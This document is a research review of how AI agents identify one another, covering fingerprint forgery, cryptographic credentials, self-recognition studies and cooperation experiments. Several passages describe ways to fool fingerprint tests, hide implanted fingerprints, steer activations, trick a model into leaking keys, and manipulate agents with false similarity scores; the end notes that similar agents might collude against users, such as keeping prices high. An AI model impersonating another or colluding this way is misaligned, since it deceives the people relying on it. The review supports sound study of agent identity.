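Imitating a model from a different family was harder in some tests. LLMmap accepted at most 6% of these fakes and MET at most 33%, but LLM-idiosyncrasies accepted more than 95%. Zhang and colleagues prove, in a simplified mathematical setting, that a small model cannot perfectly imitate a larger one on every possible question. But a tester asks a limited number of questions, and the fake only has to be convincing on those. Zhang and colleagues did not test the largest current models, and the rates could differ for those.

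A cheat may be able to pass a fingerprint test without imitating another model. Zhang and colleagues also tried sending questions that looked like a fingerprint test to the strong model, while the weak model answered everything else. LLMmap accepted this arrangement 35–70% of the time. An agent could likewise forward questions about its identity to a model it doesn't otherwise use.

### Implanted fingerprints

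Developers can also train a model to give a particular answer to a secret question, much like a password. This is called instructional fingerprinting. The training can harm the model, though. *RAFP* (2025) reports that the MMLU scores of three Llama models fell as this training went on. It proposes instead using unusual questions to which a model already gives distinctive answers, and argues that nobody could guess those answers. If an answer has five tokens, each with 50,000 possible values, a random guess has less than one chance in 10²³ of being right.

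Eavesdropping is a bigger danger than guessing, because anyone who overhears the answer can reuse it, as with any password. A developer who wanted agents to check each other regularly would therefore need a very large supply of questions.

Operators can also hide an implanted fingerprint without retraining the model. *ImF* (2025) describes instructions that make a model detect suspicious questions and give ordinary answers in place of the implanted ones. An operator could put these in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. This effectively removes the fingerprint, but it wouldn't help an outsider forge one to pass as a bearer.

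*FIT-Print* (2025) examines false claim attacks, in which a developer registers a fingerprint that also matches models others trained independently, then claims those models are copies of its own. The attack worked against the existing methods tested. Such a fingerprint would be a poor marker for agents even if nobody tried to fake it, because unrelated models would match it by accident.

### Whether models recognise their own writing

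If models could recognise their own writing, two agents running on the same model could identify each other without a key or a list of questions. Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that several models had some ability to tell their own text from text by humans or other models, and that fine-tuning could make them very good at it. Models that were better at this also tended to prefer their own answers.

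A model's preference for its own answers may explain its apparent self-recognition. If it is asked which of two answers it wrote and picks the one it thinks is better, it will usually be right without recognising anything. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Davidson and colleagues, who used different prompts in 2024, found no consistent self-recognition. Their models picked whichever answer seemed best, regardless of its source.

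Later results are also mixed. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested whether ten models could tell their own texts from each other's. Each model had written one text in ten, so a model that always denied authorship would have been right 90% of the time. Most of the models did worse, and many almost never claimed a text as their own. When they had to name which of the ten models had written a text, their answers were close to random guesses.

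A model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads, may contain useful information that its answers do not. In *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), a simple classifier could use a model's activations to distinguish its own news summaries from human ones, even when the summaries were very short. Agents would face a much harder task, because they would need to distinguish their own model's writing from that of other models. An agent would also need its model's activations, which companies that sell access to models do not normally provide.

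Models may be reacting to a familiar style rather than recognising themselves as the author. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes work by Ackerman and colleagues, who found that the chat version of a small Llama model could recognise its own text in various tasks, while the base version did poorly. Extra training taught the chat version to answer as an assistant, and may also have made it familiar with its own style. If so, it might also mistake text from a similarly trained model for its own.

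*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests that a model may also check whether a text matches what it intended to write. This might help the model recognise something it has just written, but it could hardly help with a message from another copy of the same model, because the copy reading it never had the intentions behind it.

Ackerman and colleagues also altered the model's activations to make it identify a text as its own or as someone else's, regardless of who wrote it. An operator with that kind of access could therefore make an agent accept unrelated agents or reject its own copies.

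An agent can hide its model's style by having another program rewrite its messages. Forging a style may be just as easy, since an agent can have the model it is imitating draft its messages for the normal price of using that model.

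## Cryptographic proof of identity for AI agents

An agent can copy another model's style from the text that model writes. A digital signature is also visible, but seeing any number of old signatures does not help a forger sign a new message.

### Signing a message

A signer has a secret private key and a matching public key, which anyone may have. The signer first uses a standard formula to reduce the message to a short number called a hash, which changes unpredictably if even one character of the message does. The signer then uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature, which anyone can check with the public key.

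RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, does this by raising numbers to powers and keeping the remainder after a division. In a toy example, the divisor is 33, the private key is 7 and the public key is 3. To sign a message whose hash is 4, the signer calculates 4⁷ = 16,384 and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, the recipient calculates 16³ = 4,096 and divides by 33, which leaves 4, the same as the hash. If somebody had altered the message and its hash were 5, the remainder would not match it. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the private key, so real divisors have more than 600 digits, and no known method can factor them on today's computers.

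A valid signature shows that the holder of a certain key approved the message, but not who that holder is. A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular party. If the recipient does not know the certificate's signer, another certificate can identify that signer, and so on up to an authority whose key the recipient already has. Web browsers check such certificate chains whenever they open a secure page.

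### Agent A checks agent B

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a scheme with three tokens (small signed files). An identity provider signs the first, which identifies the agent's user. The second describes the agent. The user signs the third, which authorises the agent to act and refers to the other two, for example by their hashes.

Suppose that Ann's agent, B, asks a stranger's agent, A, for some computing time, and that the token describing B includes its public key. The check could go as follows:

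1. A sends B a random number that it has never used before.
2. B replies with its request and the three tokens, and signs the request and the number together.
3. A checks the identity provider's signature on Ann's token and the token's expiry date.
4. A uses B's public key to check B's signature.
5. A checks that Ann signed the third token, that its hashes match the other two, and that it permits the request.

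An impostor that copied all three tokens would fail at step 4, because it would not have B's private key. Replaying one of B's earlier replies would also fail, because that reply would contain an old number.

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), another proposal, gives a sample token for an email assistant. The token expires after 24 hours and names the model, the company that provides it and the user. It allows the agent to read emails, draft them and view a calendar, so an email service could let the agent write a draft but refuse to send it.

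### From the owner to the computation

These tokens mainly establish who is responsible for an agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed an ID for each instance of a system, roughly a single chat session. The ID could link to safety certificates, earlier incidents or the instance that created this one. To rely on an ID, the recipient must know that nobody altered it in transit, that it comes from its supposed author, and that it belongs to the instance presenting it. Existing cryptography can help with all three. But the recipient must also trust the ID's author, because a false safety certificate can carry a valid signature.

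Remote attestation can show which software and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are on a machine. A processor with a built-in private key computes a hash of what it has loaded, then signs the hash together with A's random number. A checks the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with one the model's developer has published. The weak models that fooled LLMmap after fine-tuning would fail this test, because changing a single weight changes the hash. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) notes that agents from the same release share a hash of their weights, so the hash identifies the model but not the agent.

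B could try to cheat by getting the attestation from one machine and writing its messages on another. To prevent this, the attested software can create its own signing key and include the public half in the attestation. A then accepts only messages signed with that key.

A zero-knowledge proof does not require trusted hardware. The operator publishes a commitment to the weights, a short number that commits the operator to them without revealing them. With each answer, the operator sends a proof that those weights produced the answer from the stated input. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), anyone can check such a proof in milliseconds to seconds, but producing it is the bottleneck.

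*DiFR* (2025) cites a figure showing that zkLLM, one of these systems, takes 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. A model makes about one pass for each token it writes, so proving a 2,000-token reply would take more than 18 days, and proving a 20-token reply would take about four and a half hours. The model dates from 2023 and is small by current standards.

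*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares zkLLM with a much faster method, using a 7-billion-parameter model:

| | zkLLM | Faster method |
|---|---|---|
| **Time to prove** | 388 seconds | A few milliseconds |
| **Time to check** | 2.36 seconds | 0.012 seconds |
| **Size of proof** | 183 kB | About 3.4 MB |

With the faster method, the operator commits to all the intermediate values of the calculation but reveals only those along a path through the network. The method is therefore only a spot check, and it exposes some of the weights. It may still suit agents better, since few could wait minutes for each word.

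### Standards in 2026

Companies have long used certificates and standards such as OAuth, which lets a user give a program limited access to an account. Many agents use cruder credentials. *Back to the Future*, a post by the US standards agency NIST, describes people who share their own passwords with agents, or give them fixed API keys that work for anyone who finds them.

OAuth is poorly suited to agents. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth assumes a person is present to consent and that authority passes only once, from one program to one service. But if Ann authorises agent B, B may ask C for help, and C may ask D. D should then be able to prove every authorisation in the chain back to Ann, but no widely deployed token format carries such a chain in verifiable form.

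The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, has several relevant drafts in progress. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) recommends giving each agent a unique identifier and short-lived credentials based on existing standards. An IETF working group adopted this draft and has since replaced it with its own version. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), another group's draft, describes how a program can sign its requests to websites, which look up its public key at a standard address.

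In February, NIST began an *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) that includes research on agent identity. That month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a NIST project to apply existing standards to agents. The project will start with agents inside companies and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later, although a marker would matter most for those agents. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarizes public comments and still invites more. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to know whether agent IDs would work at scale, and the state of these drafts suggests it still is.

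### Signatures compared with statistical marks

Signatures are much harder to forge than watermarks or fingerprints, and they work as well on short messages as on long ones. But because they depend on keys and issuers, they have weaknesses that a natural fingerprint lacks.

| | Signed credentials | Watermarks and fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| **Forgery** | Practically impossible without a key | Often possible by imitation |
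| **Key theft** | The thief passes every check until the credential expires or the issuer cancels it | A stolen watermark key allows forgery, but a natural fingerprint has no key |
| **Replay** | A fresh random number prevents it | A copied text keeps its watermark |
| **Revocation** | The issuer can cancel a credential or let it expire | The developer can change the key or model, but old texts keep their marks |
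| **Privacy** | Can reveal the owner and link separate encounters | Usually reveals only the model or service |
| **Dependence on an issuer** | Someone must vouch for the key | A watermark needs the developer's help, but a natural fingerprint does not |

Short credential lifetimes limit the damage from theft. Suppose a thief uses B's key to get help worth 3 once a minute. The thief can collect 4,320 if the credential lasts 24 hours, but only 15 if it lasts five minutes. Kasselman and colleagues regard short lifetimes as an alternative to cancelling credentials. They also say that the language model must never have access to the keys, because an attacker could hide instructions in a web page or message that trick the model into disclosing them.

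Privacy is harder to reconcile with the purpose of a marker. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way for websites to admit the programs they want and limit their requests without linking a request to a specific sender. But an agent that cannot tell who refused to help it will struggle to hold anyone responsible.

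### The same weights with different instructions

Suppose agent A helps any other agent that can prove it runs a certain model, because that model usually returns favours. One operator tells its agent to return favours, and another tells its agent to accept help without returning it. Both agents can prove they run the model. Chan and colleagues point out that instances of the same system can behave differently because of their users' instructions, an attacker who has hijacked them, or a malfunction.

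The second agent is a falsebeard, like a green beard's descendant that has kept the marker but lost the helping behaviour. Better cryptography would not stop it, because its marker is genuine.

But if the credential also names the agent's owner, others can fine the owner whenever they can prove the agent refused to help, just as the village in the earlier example fines anyone who refuses.

### Programs that read each other

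In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz described a way to join marker and behaviour. Each player submits a program to play a one-shot game, and each program can read the other's source code before it chooses. Consider a program that helps if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise refuses. With b = 3 and c = 1, the player in each row gets:

| | Against the matching program | Against a program that always refuses |
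|---|---|---|
| **Matching program** | 2 | 0 |
| **Always refuse** | 0 | 0 |
| **Always help** | −1 | −1 |

If both players submit the matching program, each gets 2. A player who submits anything else gets 0 at best, because the other program detects the difference and refuses to cooperate. So neither player can gain by switching programs, even though they meet only once. A falsebeard would need exactly the same text but different behaviour, which is impossible if the text fully determines what the program does.

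But one extra space in the code stops two such programs from cooperating. Updates cause the same problem. If half of 100 agents install a new version, a random partner has the same version only 49 times out of 99, and cooperation falls by about half.

Barasz and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced matching with proof. Their program FairBot helps if it can prove, in a formal system of logic, that the other program will help it. Two FairBots might seem stuck, each waiting for the other. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out why they are not:

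1. Let P be the statement that FairBot helps FairBot.
2. If a proof of P exists, FairBot will find it and help, which makes P true.
3. The formal system can establish this from FairBot's code. It therefore proves that if P is provable, P is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves this about a statement also proves the statement itself.
5. A proof of P therefore exists, and both FairBots find it and help.

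If FairBot's partner always refuses, FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and refuses too, as long as the formal system proves nothing false. FairBot does not compare program texts, so two versions written by different people can cooperate. But it cannot cooperate with Tennenholtz's matching program, which refuses because their texts differ. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends this kind of cooperation to programs with limited computing power.

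### What language-model agents would have to attest

For a language-model agent, the counterpart of the source code is everything that affects its decision. An attestation would have to cover the weights, the full prompt, any stored memory, the tools, and the software that connects them. It would also have to cover how the agent picks tokens at random, since the same model with the same prompt can give different answers. And it would have to show that the operator cannot override the result.

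Even then, two agents would rarely match, because they work for different people on different tasks. Comparing their prompts could also reveal private information. FairBot's method is no easier to apply, since nobody can currently prove how a model with billions of parameters will respond in every conversation.

A small program outside the model could make the decision instead. Suppose A and B run the same exchange program on trusted hardware. Each model negotiates as it likes and then places what it has promised, such as a file or a payment, under the program's control. The two programs check each other's hashes and complete the exchange only if the hashes match. The prompts can stay private, because neither model can withdraw what it promised once both have committed.

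This would link the marker to the behaviour, much as a single green-beard gene does, but only for help that the program can deliver itself, such as releasing a file. The program couldn't make a model give careful advice.

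## Do AI agents cooperate with those that carry the same label?

Proof that two agents run the same model may give each a reason to help the other, though it does not force either to. If they reason alike, they will probably make the same choice, so an agent that decides to help can expect help in return.

### Choices that go together

Suppose agent A believes that agent B will help with probability q if A helps, and will refuse if A refuses. Helping then gives A an average of bq − c, and refusing gives 0, so A expects to do better by helping if

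q > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, q must exceed one third. The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with the correlation between choices in place of relatedness. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues derive the same threshold in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026). They use a new kind of equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy if each of the others makes the same change with probability q. This is the ordinary Nash equilibrium when q is 0, and everyone in the donation game then refuses to help. When q is 1, the players choose the strategy that is best for them if they all use it.

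Philosophers disagree about whether A should reason this way. Evidential decision theorists think A should consider what its choice indicates about B's, and helping is evidence that B will help too. Causal decision theorists think only the effects of A's choice matter. A's help cannot cause B to help, so A gets c more by refusing, whatever B does.

A test question that Kundu and colleagues quote shows why the causal view is attractive. In it, a gene causes both heart attacks and late rising. Early rising is usually a good sign, but setting an alarm clock doesn't protect the heart. Causal theorists think that helping B because doing so is a good sign about B is the same mistake as setting the alarm to protect the heart. Evidential theorists can reply that the cases differ, because two copies of a program reach their decisions by the same calculation.

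*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* avoids this dispute by studying what policy a person should give an agent. Two people each submit a policy, and both agents see a noisy measure of how different the policies are before they choose. A simple policy is to help if the measure is at or below some threshold. Suppose helping gives the other agent 3 and takes 1 from the helper, and the measure is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1. If both people choose a threshold of 1, both agents always help and get 2 each. If one person lowers their threshold to 0.8, their agent helps 60% of the time, but the other agent now helps only 80% of the time. The first agent then averages 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 = 1.8, which is less than the 2 it got before.

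Even a causal decision theorist would leave the threshold at 1, because submitting a different policy causes the other agent to help less. In this example, the argument works whenever b is at least twice c.

Neural networks did not easily learn such policies in a more complex version of the game. In 26 runs without prior training, they generally ended up defecting. In 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against both exact copies of itself and random networks, and 26 of those runs reached partial cooperation. The average payoff was a little over halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation.

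### Comparing policies instead of tags

Freely chosen tags cannot make cooperation an equilibrium in the donation game, because a defector can display any tag without changing its policy. If agents compare policies instead, cooperators can detect a defector because its policy differs from theirs. As with programs that read each other's code, an agent could match a cooperator's policy exactly only by cooperating itself.

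The mechanism also differs from a green-beard gene, which spreads because the recipient carries a copy of it. Suppose A can give up 1 point so that B gains 3, and B can't do anything for A. A green-beard gene in A would still gain from the gift if B carries it, but an agent that helps only because its choice is correlated with its partner's would have no reason to give, because B makes no choice.

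### Telling a model that it faces itself

A label such as a model's name is much cruder than a comparison of policies, but agents may still respond to it. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested this with a public goods game of 20 rounds. In each round, two models received 10 points each and decided how many to put into a common pool. The pool grew by 60%, and the players divided it equally. For each point a player contributed, that player lost 0.2 points and the other gained 0.8, as in a donation game.

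The researchers told the models either that they were playing "another AI agent" or that they were playing themselves, by name. The second statement was false in the first two studies, because GPT-4o was playing Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick was playing Qwen3. Depending on the condition, the researchers also told the models to prioritise collective welfare, told them to prioritise their own payoff, or gave them only the rules. The table shows how average contributions changed in the first study when models were told they were playing themselves.

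| Model | Both players told to prioritise collective welfare | Both players told to prioritise their own payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | −2.3 points | +3.0 points |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | −0.4 | +3.3 |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | −1.1 | +2.0 |
| **Qwen3** | −2.8 | +2.6 |

The same label increased cooperation under selfish instructions and reduced it under collective ones. Llama did not follow this pattern when the two players had different instructions. Long and Teplica are not sure why the label had these effects. The models seldom mentioned that they were playing themselves, though they occasionally wrote that both players had similar reasoning abilities.

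The effect varied with the set-up. The first study reminded the models of their opponent's identity in every round, and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes remarked on the repetition. The second study reworded the instructions, dropped the reminders and no longer asked the models for reasoning. The largest average difference fell from 4.2 points to 1.3.

In the third study, four copies of the same model actually played together. Under collective instructions, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama and Qwen3 contributed more when told they were playing with copies of themselves, although for Qwen3 this lasted only five rounds. This was the opposite of the first study's result, but the group size and wording had also changed, so it is hard to tell what caused the reversal. Only 7 of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant.

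A model's name may matter mainly as a clue to how the other player thinks. In an experiment cited by Kundu and colleagues, Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026) told agents whether the other player would reach the same conclusion as they did. Cooperation depended on whether agents expected the other player to reason the same way, not on whether the two shared a model.

### Similarity from 0 to 100%

Kundu and colleagues used a similarity score instead of a label. They asked nine models to play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma equivalent to a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, and told them how similar the other agent's decision-making was to theirs, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. When the instructions did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

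| Model | Response as the similarity score rose |
|---|---|
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B** | Sharp switch from full defection to full cooperation |
| **Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20** | Gradual change from full defection to full cooperation |
| **Qwen 3.5 27B** | Change from full defection to full cooperation |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | Cooperation peaked at 70% when the score was 80%, then fell to zero |
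| **GPT-5.4 mini** | Always defected |
| **GPT-4o** | Mixed both choices throughout, with cooperation rising slowly |

The first six models reached full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%. The threshold from the formula above is 50%, since c/b is one half. Kundu and colleagues also raised b to 5 and then to 10, which lowered the formula's threshold to 20% and then 10%. At these values of b, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost every time once the score reached 10–30%. These models therefore seem to have weighed the expected payoffs.

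The models' written reasoning also suggests that they cooperated out of self-interest rather than loyalty to their own kind. All the models whose reasoning Kundu and colleagues analysed often referred to their own payoff and rarely mentioned the total payoff of both players. Arguments that similar players will reach the same decision became more common as the score rose.

GPT-5.4 mini drew the opposite conclusion from the same premise. Given a score of 100%, it reasoned that defecting was better whatever the other player did, that the other player would reason the same way, and that both would therefore defect. An evidential decision theorist would reply that if both players are certain to choose alike, they can only both cooperate or both defect, and both do better by cooperating.

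Claude Haiku 4.5 used both arguments. In one response to a score of 80%, it calculated that cooperating was worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4, and cooperated. Those figures assume that an agent that does not match its choice will do the opposite, which raises the threshold from 50% to 75%. In another response at that score, it argued that both players would recognise defection as the better choice. At 100%, it followed the argument for defection. There were only ten responses at each score, so the peak cooperation rate of 70% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

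The wording also mattered. When the models were told how different the other agent was instead of how similar (20% different instead of 80% similar, for example), Gemma cooperated only if the difference was zero, Claude stopped cooperating altogether, and Gemini's behavior hardly changed.

Adding a third player made cooperation harder. Kundu and colleagues' formula again gives a threshold of 50% in their three-player public goods game, but DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time. The formula describes some models fairly well in two-player games but predicts behavior in larger groups poorly.

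Kundu and colleagues chose models that were relatively cheap to run, and the largest current models may behave differently. They cite Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models tended to have more favourable attitudes to evidential decision theory. If this trend continues, more agents may treat similarity as a reason to cooperate.

### Scores based on coin tosses

A similarity score is useful only if it helps predict what the other agent will do. Kundu and colleagues tested whether models noticed this by telling them that the score came from one of ten sources, including moral dilemmas, expert-level academic questions, a questionnaire about career interests and the game the agents were about to play. The instructions encouraged the models to think hard about how relevant the source was.

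Similar tastes in jobs, such as how much an agent would like to drive a bus, led to about as much cooperation as similar answers to moral questions. This time Claude kept cooperating at the highest scores, so its earlier peak at 80% seems to have depended on the wording.

Two of the sources produced random scores. The experimenters told the models that an outside process had tossed coins or rolled dice for each agent, and that the score measured how often the results matched. Gemini and Claude still cooperated more when the score was high. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified such scores as meaningless, but they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%.

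In another test, five models judged for themselves how similar they were to other models. Each read another model's answers and reasoning, without seeing its own, and gave a percentage. The ratings were high regardless of which questions the answers came from, and they depended more on the judge than on the model being judged. They fell when the judge saw only the answers, so the reasoning seems to have made other models look more similar.

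These ratings can be very misleading. On the expert-level questions, the models' answers often differed. When agents received a score based on how often their answers matched, they defected almost every time and averaged 1.02, where mutual defection gives 1 and mutual cooperation gives 2. When they received the models' own ratings instead, they averaged 1.62, even though they were no more alike.

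Agents that all respond in this way benefit from overrating their similarity, but doing so also makes them easy to exploit. A defector that can supply a high score or write an explanation in a familiar style can exploit them without being similar to them.

If agents accept a meaningless score as readily as a real one, they are protected only if faking greatly reduces the faker's payoff, as with any marker whose fakes go unnoticed. With b = 2 and c = 1, a faker gets 2 from an agent that always accepts high scores, while a true bearer gets 1 from another true bearer. The reduction must therefore exceed 1 per encounter, but inventing a percentage takes no effort. Kundu and colleagues warn that people could use false similarity scores to manipulate deployed agents.

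Even when the score is honest, an agent could answer moral questions exactly as its target does and still defect in the game. A score based on a questionnaire is therefore closer to a tag than to the comparison of policies in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, where any change that makes an agent defect more also makes it look less similar.

Meulemans and colleagues (2026) let agents infer similarity from records of past play. According to Kundu and colleagues, these agents saw either complete histories of their own interactions or records of how both agents had played against the same third parties. These records are harder to invent than a percentage, especially if the agent collected them itself, but a cheat could cooperate until an important decision and then defect.

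### Groups that split along their labels

The agents in these experiments had a conflict of interest, and nearly all of them defected when they had no information about similarity. Labels may have a different effect on agents that share a goal. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) gave groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents from up to five model families a task that all members of a group would succeed or fail at together.

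In one game, the agents had to elect a leader. Each round went as follows:

1. Every agent voted for a candidate.
2. It sent its vote and a short message to two other agents of its choice.
3. In the next round, it saw only the messages that others had sent to it.

The group succeeded if one candidate received at least three quarters of the votes within 20 rounds. In the other game, the agents voted to remove members one at a time until only a few remained. An agent's reward did not depend on who became leader or who stayed in the group.

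Agents in some groups saw no labels. In other groups, they saw every agent's true model family, including their own. A third condition shuffled the names so that every agent had a false one, and a Gemma model might appear to itself and others as Qwen.

Del Giudice and colleagues then recorded how often agents adopted the votes that others had sent them, and used a program to find clusters of agents that tended to agree. They scored how well these clusters matched the model families, where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means a perfect match.

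| Condition | Leader election | Removing members |
|---|---|---|
| **No labels** | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| **True family names** | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| **Shuffled names, matched to the name shown** | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
| **Shuffled names, matched to the true family** | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 |

Each game had six set-ups, combining three group sizes with families of equal or unequal size. The researchers ran each set-up 50 times in every condition. By their criterion, the group split along the visible labels in all 24 experiments with true or shuffled names and in none of the 12 without labels.

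Shuffling the names separates the effect of the label from that of the model. If agents had recognised their own family's writing style, the clusters should have followed the true families. Del Giudice and colleagues also measured the probability each agent's model assigned to other agents' messages and votes. Messages from the same true family were slightly more predictable whatever the label, but agents leaned towards the votes of those that shared their visible label.

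Groups also divided when the labels were colours such as teal and coral, so the split did not depend on the reputation of particular companies. This resembles Tajfel's experiments, in which meaningless categories were enough to make people favour their own group.

### What the labels cost

Averaged over the two games, groups with true labels used 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens than groups without labels, and their success rate was 81% rather than 96%. These success rates appear to leave out the hardest set-up, in which 25 agents removed members. In that set-up, 8 of 100 groups without labels succeeded, and no group with labels did.

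The voting rule helps explain why a split matters. In a group of nine with three families of three, a leader needs seven votes. Two families together have only six, so a leader needs votes from all three, and the group can't succeed if agents vote only with those that share their label.

It is less clear why the agents split in the first place. They had little basis for preferring one leader to another, so labels may have given them an obvious first choice, which would have differed between agents with different labels. But the groups also split when the choice of leader mattered, because they had to answer difficult science questions and submit the elected leader's answer. Groups with true labels answered correctly about a tenth less often than groups without labels.

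These experiments were limited to fairly small open-weight models, with roughly 20 to 35 billion parameters where their names include a size. No agent had to give anything up to help another, so the games measured how well agents agree rather than whether they make sacrifices for their own kind. Del Giudice and colleagues conclude that visible labels always impair coordination, but two games designed for the study and one set of questions are too little evidence for that. Labels might help if they showed which agent was best at a particular task.

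### When a label is worth having

Kundu and colleagues found that information about similarity can help, while Del Giudice and colleagues found that labels can do harm. These results are compatible because the first study began with almost no cooperation, while nearly all groups in the second succeeded without labels.

The donation game shows the same trade-off. Suppose a large population has five equally common labels, and agents help only those who share theirs. With b = 3 and c = 1, a fifth of meetings lead to help, so each agent averages 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. This is better than the average of 0 if nobody helped, but much worse than the average of 2 if everybody did.

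For agents working on a shared task, the sensible default is therefore to hide labels that the task does not require. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend showing agents only what each of them can do, while the program that coordinates them records which models they run. The operator can still trace mistakes and hold providers accountable.

Strangers with conflicting interests may have no one to coordinate them, and a label or score could be their only reason to cooperate. When Kundu and colleagues based similarity on moral questions or personality tests, agents achieved about 72% of the possible gain. This was better than most of the other mechanisms in the study, but agents gained more when they could make enforceable contracts.

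More cooperation between agents can harm others. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents might collude against their users or third parties. For example, two sellers' agents that recognise each other as the same model could both keep their prices high, so customers would pay more.
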